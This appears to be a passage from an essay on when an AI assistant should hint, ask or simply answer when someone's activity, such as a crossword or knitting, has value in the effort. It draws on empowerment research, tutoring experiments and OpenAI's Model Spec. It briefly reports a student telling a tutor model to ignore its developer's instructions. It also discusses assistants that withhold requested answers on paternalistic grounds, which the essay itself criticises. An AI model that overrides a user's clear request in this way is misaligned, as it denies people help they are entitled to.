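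Telling does so badly because it can't be undone. If she wanted the answer and got a hint, she can ask again, so she loses only 0.6. But if she wanted to work it out and the assistant told her, she loses 4. If she could forget the word at will, so that she also lost only 0.6 by hearing it, telling would be best for any q up to a third. Unwanted help is easier to undo in some crafts, such as knitting, where a knitter can unravel a sleeve that a machine made without her permission.

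Whether to ask also depends on how much of a burden the question is. If asking lowers utility by 0.4, it is best only when q is between 0.1 and 0.33, and above a reduction of about 0.52 it is never best. A question about every clue would soon become a nuisance, but an assistant could ask once at the start of a puzzle and remember the reply.

### Requests made during a game

A direct request for the answer during play is good evidence of what someone wants within the game, but much weaker evidence of why they are playing. A striving player sincerely wants to win during the game, and may ask for help that they would have turned down when deciding how to play. In *Games*, his book about games as an art form, Nguyen gives the example of charades at a party. His goal is to win, but his purpose is to have fun, and if he plays so aggressively that everyone is miserable, he can win and still fail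 in his purpose.

In the role-playing game *Sign*, players take the parts of deaf children in Nicaragua in the 1970s, who had no sign language and invented one. Each player has a private truth to communicate in silence, using a few signs that the group makes up. Nguyen has added a house rule that nobody reveals their truth afterwards, so the players never find out whether anyone understood them, and his fellow players agree that this makes the game better. A player who keeps failing might be very glad of an interpreter, but an interpreter would ruin the game by giving the players what they were struggling for.

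Suppose q is 0.5 before the crossword solver says anything. When stuck, a person who wants to work out the word requests the answer 30 percent of the time, and a person who only wants the answer requests it 90 percent of the time. A request then lowers q to 0.25, where asking the solver which they want is still the best choice. To lower q to 0.05, the request would have to be 19 times as likely from someone who only wants the answer as from someone who wants to work it out.

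Asking a person to confirm a request would help if she made it by mistake. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) calculates how many times a machine should ask for confirmation before acting on an order. In its model, a person chooses between two orders and makes a mistake at each step with a fixed probability. With a mistake rate of 10 percent and a discount factor of 0.99, obeying at once gives the person a discounted chance of about 0.89 of getting what they want. One confirmation raises this to 0.964, and a second lowers it to 0.958. If people make mistakes only 1 percent of the time, obeying at once is slightly better than asking for confirmation.

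However, this model treats each mistake as independent of the last. A frustrated solver will probably still be frustrated two seconds later, when the app asks if she is sure. If one time in ten she would say "just tell me" and regret it, the value of asking her falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and hinting becomes the best choice at any q above 0.4. The app would do better to ask how much help she wants with the whole puzzle before she gets stuck.

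### Graded hints and study modes

Graded hints make it less important to guess correctly what the solver wants. For "Patient fisher", an app could suggest thinking of an animal, then a bird, then give the letter H and finally the word, moving on only when the solver taps the screen. Someone who wants the answer can get it with a few extra taps. If grading raises the value of a hint to that person from 0.4 to 0.7, hinting becomes the best choice at any q above a third.

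People can also keep requesting hints until they reach the answer. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) cite research on older tutoring systems in which learners who did this tended to learn less. The researchers looked for a way to discourage it without withholding anything. In an experiment with 704 people, most participants practised fractions with a chatbot that gave general guidance unless they explicitly asked for the whole solution. Everyone then took a test without AI.

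Some participants saw a message between exercises describing how much help they had requested and what this meant for their learning. Some earned points for effort: 10 for a correct answer with no help or only general guidance, 5 if they used an intermediate result, and 1 if they asked for the whole solution. The message cut the odds of asking for the whole solution by about half. For example, if 40 percent of people would otherwise have asked, about 24 percent would ask after seeing the message. It also improved test results. The researchers found no evidence that the points affected either outcome.

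The participants were practising a skill, so a message about learning gave them a reason to hold back from using help. The same message would mean little to someone who does crosswords for fun. Reminding that person that they had hoped to finish today's puzzle themselves might have a similar effect, but nobody in this experiment was solving puzzles for pleasure.

Users can also choose what kind of help they want before they get stuck, by switching on a mode. Maier and colleagues list ChatGPT Study Mode, Gemini Guided Learning and Claude Learning Mode, which all emphasise guiding questions and support for a learner's own reasoning. Switching one on is a decision about how to work, so it reveals more about someone's purpose than a request made halfway through a hard problem. But these modes are for learners, and someone solving a crossword may not consider herself a learner.

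Restrictions like these have drawbacks even for students. Maier and colleagues cite evidence that withholding answers can demotivate weaker learners and make them more dependent on the system, and that people may get around the limits when an unrestricted assistant is available. A crossword solver can open one in another browser tab, so a hints-only mode will work only while she wants it to.

### What OpenAI tells its models

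OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. In one example, a developer has told a model to tutor a ninth-grade student in maths by giving hints instead of solutions. The student tells the model to ignore those instructions and solve the problem. OpenAI wants the model to keep guiding the student, because a developer's instructions outrank a user's.

People who set limits for themselves get less protection. When two instructions have the same rank, the later one normally replaces the earlier one. If a puzzle solver says at breakfast that she wants only hints, then says "just tell me" at noon, both instructions are hers, so the model should give her the answer. But OpenAI also wants models to consider the intent behind an instruction, so the model might check with her first.

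OpenAI wants its models to generally assume that a user who hasn't expressed a preference wants what an average, reasonable person would want, and to avoid trivial questions. This is a poor guide when people want opposite things, because giving a crossword answer that most people would welcome spoils the clue for the rest. But OpenAI also wants models acting on someone's behalf to be cautious when the person's goals are unclear, and to minimise irreversible harm. Its examples of side effects include purchases, emails and deleted files. Spoiling a crossword matters less than deleting a file, but it can be harder to undo.

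For longer tasks, OpenAI wants the user and the model to agree on a scope, which covers the sub-goals the model may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it must stop and check. The model must stay within this scope even if going further seems to be in the user's interest. This could work well for crafts, because a knitter could hand over the sleeves and keep the rest. The suggested format has fields for tools, time and cost, so she would have to explain her wishes in the space for additional details.

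OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow this guidance.

### Keeping options open

To avoid guessing what people want, some researchers train assistants to increase a person's empowerment, meaning how much the person's actions can affect what happens next. *AvE* (2020) measures it as the logarithm of the number of distinguishable future states the person can reach. Using base 2, someone who can reach eight rooms has 3 bits of empowerment, and unlocking eight more gives them 4. The assistant can unlock doors without knowing which room the person wants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) compares this kind of assistant to a good parent, who helps a child make decisions that matter without prescribing an outcome.

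In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a language model that helps people write code. Their assistant completes the predictable parts and stops when the programmer has a real decision to make. To create training examples, they cut existing programs at random points and used a language model to estimate how likely the next stretch of code was. They kept the longest stretch whose combined probability was above a threshold. Suppose the next four pieces of code have probabilities of 99, 98, 95 and 50 percent. The combined probability is 92 percent after three pieces and 46 percent after four, so with a threshold of 80 percent the assistant learns to write three and leave the fourth to the programmer.

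Eighteen people compared this assistant with an untrained one limited to short suggestions, without knowing which was which. The new assistant interrupted less, making about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333, and its suggestions were about half as long. Seventy-eight percent of participants thought they would enjoy using it more.

This should suit programmers who like making design decisions and dislike typing. But people sometimes enjoy predictable work. A plain row of knitting is very predictable, but someone who knits to relax may want to do every row. Crossword answers can be predictable too. Ellis and colleagues gave the language model only the code so far, not the problem the code was supposed to solve. If a crossword app used the same method but also gave the model the clue, "HERON" would probably pass the threshold, and the app would fill in the word the solver hoped to find.

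Heitzig and Potham define power as the ability to attain a wide range of goals, where each goal is a set of states of the world. The power score rises with the sum of the squared chances of attaining each possible goal. Squaring favours reliability, so one goal that is certain to be attained counts for more than two that each have a 50 percent chance. Suppose a solver has a 50 percent chance of finishing the crossword unaided but would then have no time for a walk before dark. The table covers only three of her possible goals and leaves out discounting.

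| What the assistant does | Finished grid | Finished grid, solved unaided | Finished grid and a walk | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leaves her alone** | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.5 |
| **Fills in the grid** | 100% | 0% | 100% | 2 |
| **Adds a button that fills in the grid** | 100% | 50% | 100% | 2.25 |

Filling in the grid scores four times as much as leaving her alone, although it prevents her from solving the puzzle herself, which may be the one thing she cares about. Adding the button scores highest, so an assistant using this measure would offer her the answers rather than impose them. But the button scores higher than filling in the grid only if the state records who solved the puzzle. If it records just the letters, solving the grid unaided is no longer a separate goal, and both actions score 2.

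The measure fails to protect the activity because it gives every goal the same weight. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a future version could give more weight to the goals a person seems to have. If solving the puzzle unaided had 90 percent of the weight and the other two goals 5 percent each, leaving her alone would score about 0.24 and filling in the grid 0.1. However, the assistant would then have to infer what she wants, which the approach was designed to avoid.

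Games also depend on people giving up options. If the solver asks an app to hide the answers until six o'clock, she is asking for less power in this sense. Heitzig and Potham's assistant would sometimes offer fewer choices, but only because people choose badly from long menus. It would have no reason to remove a choice that she could make well but would rather not have. Having the answers available may do some harm even when she never looks at them, if Inzlicht and colleagues are right that effort feels meaningless when there is an obvious way to avoid it.

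After AI arrived, the volunteers who reconstructed video games could still work by hand, but some of them lost their reason for doing it. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that helping one person can reduce a bystander's empowerment, but measuring what bystanders can do would miss much of what these volunteers lost.

### The paternalism objection

An adult who asks for the answer to a crossword clue and gets a hint could reasonably object that her question was clear and that how she does her crossword is none of the assistant's business. She knows whether she is tired, has a friend waiting or has already spent an hour on the clue. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation or intent.

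The difference between playing a game and choosing how to play it explains how she could ask for something that defeats her purpose, but it doesn't answer her complaint, because it doesn't explain why an assistant should favor the purpose she had at breakfast. It's quite likely that she changed her mind, since, as Camp points out, people's motives shift during a game. An assistant that ignored requests whenever they seemed to conflict with some deeper purpose could also justify refusing almost anything, using process value as an excuse to make people work when they had asked not to.

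The earlier calculation treated a hint as less useful to someone who wanted the answer, but it left out that a person who asks outright and doesn't get the answer also loses some control over her own affairs. If that loss lowers the hint's value to her by 1, to −0.6, hinting is best only when q is above about 0.88, and asking her which she wants is best for almost every value of q. The objection is therefore a strong argument against deciding on someone's behalf that she would prefer a hint, but not against finding out whether she would.

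Asking users whether they want help leaves the decision with them, and so does offering a hint with the full answer visibly one tap away. Neither is completely neutral. "Do you want me to spoil it?" will probably get more refusals than "Shall I tell you?", and the app's default will decide for people who don't choose. The message in Maier and colleagues' experiment also influenced people, though they could see it and ask for the solution anyway. An app that secretly swaps in easier clues, or an assistant that arranges for the gondola to close, is much harder to defend because the user never has a chance to object.

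Asking too many questions can also weaken the control the questions are meant to protect. OpenAI warns that people who have to confirm every trivial action may start confirming everything out of habit.

High ratings from users do not prove that an assistant is getting this right. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, found that people gave higher ratings to interactions with more potential to disempower them. The study suggests that assistants could check in with users from time to time and remember what they value. An assistant could check in with the solver between puzzles, when she is not stuck. If she says then that she likes being told the answers, the assistant should believe her.

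### When an assistant keeps score

An assistant that remembers how someone likes to work has to keep a record, which a designer can easily turn into a score. A crossword app might show the percentage of clues the solver has answered without help. This seems harmless, and it might even encourage her to do what she says she wants.

Scores can also change what people want. Nguyen reports that the board game designer Reiner Knizia considers the scoring system his central tool, because it creates the players' motivation. In a board game this is part of the fun, and the players stop caring about collecting green tokens when they put the game away. A hobby may go on for decades, so a person may never stop caring about its score.

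A simple measure, often a number, can then replace the richer values a person started with, which Nguyen calls "value capture." Suppose the solver took up crosswords because she loved the moment when a difficult clue made sense. To keep her figure at 100 percent, she starts choosing easier puzzles and turns down a hint that would have taught her a new type of clue. Something similar seems to have happened on decomp.dev, where some people ended up paying for AI just to raise a percentage.

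Not every score has this effect. The points in Maier and colleagues' experiment made no detectable difference, perhaps because people earned them in a short set of fraction exercises and had little reason to care about them. Someone may find it harder to ignore a number attached to a hobby she loves if she sees it every morning for years.

An assistant that learns from behaviour could make the problem worse. It would infer from the solver's choice of easy puzzles that she prefers them, and recommend more. After a year the inference might be correct, because she would have come to care about a number the app introduced. A designer could reduce this risk by showing the number only when she asks, and by occasionally offering her a hard puzzle that does not affect it.
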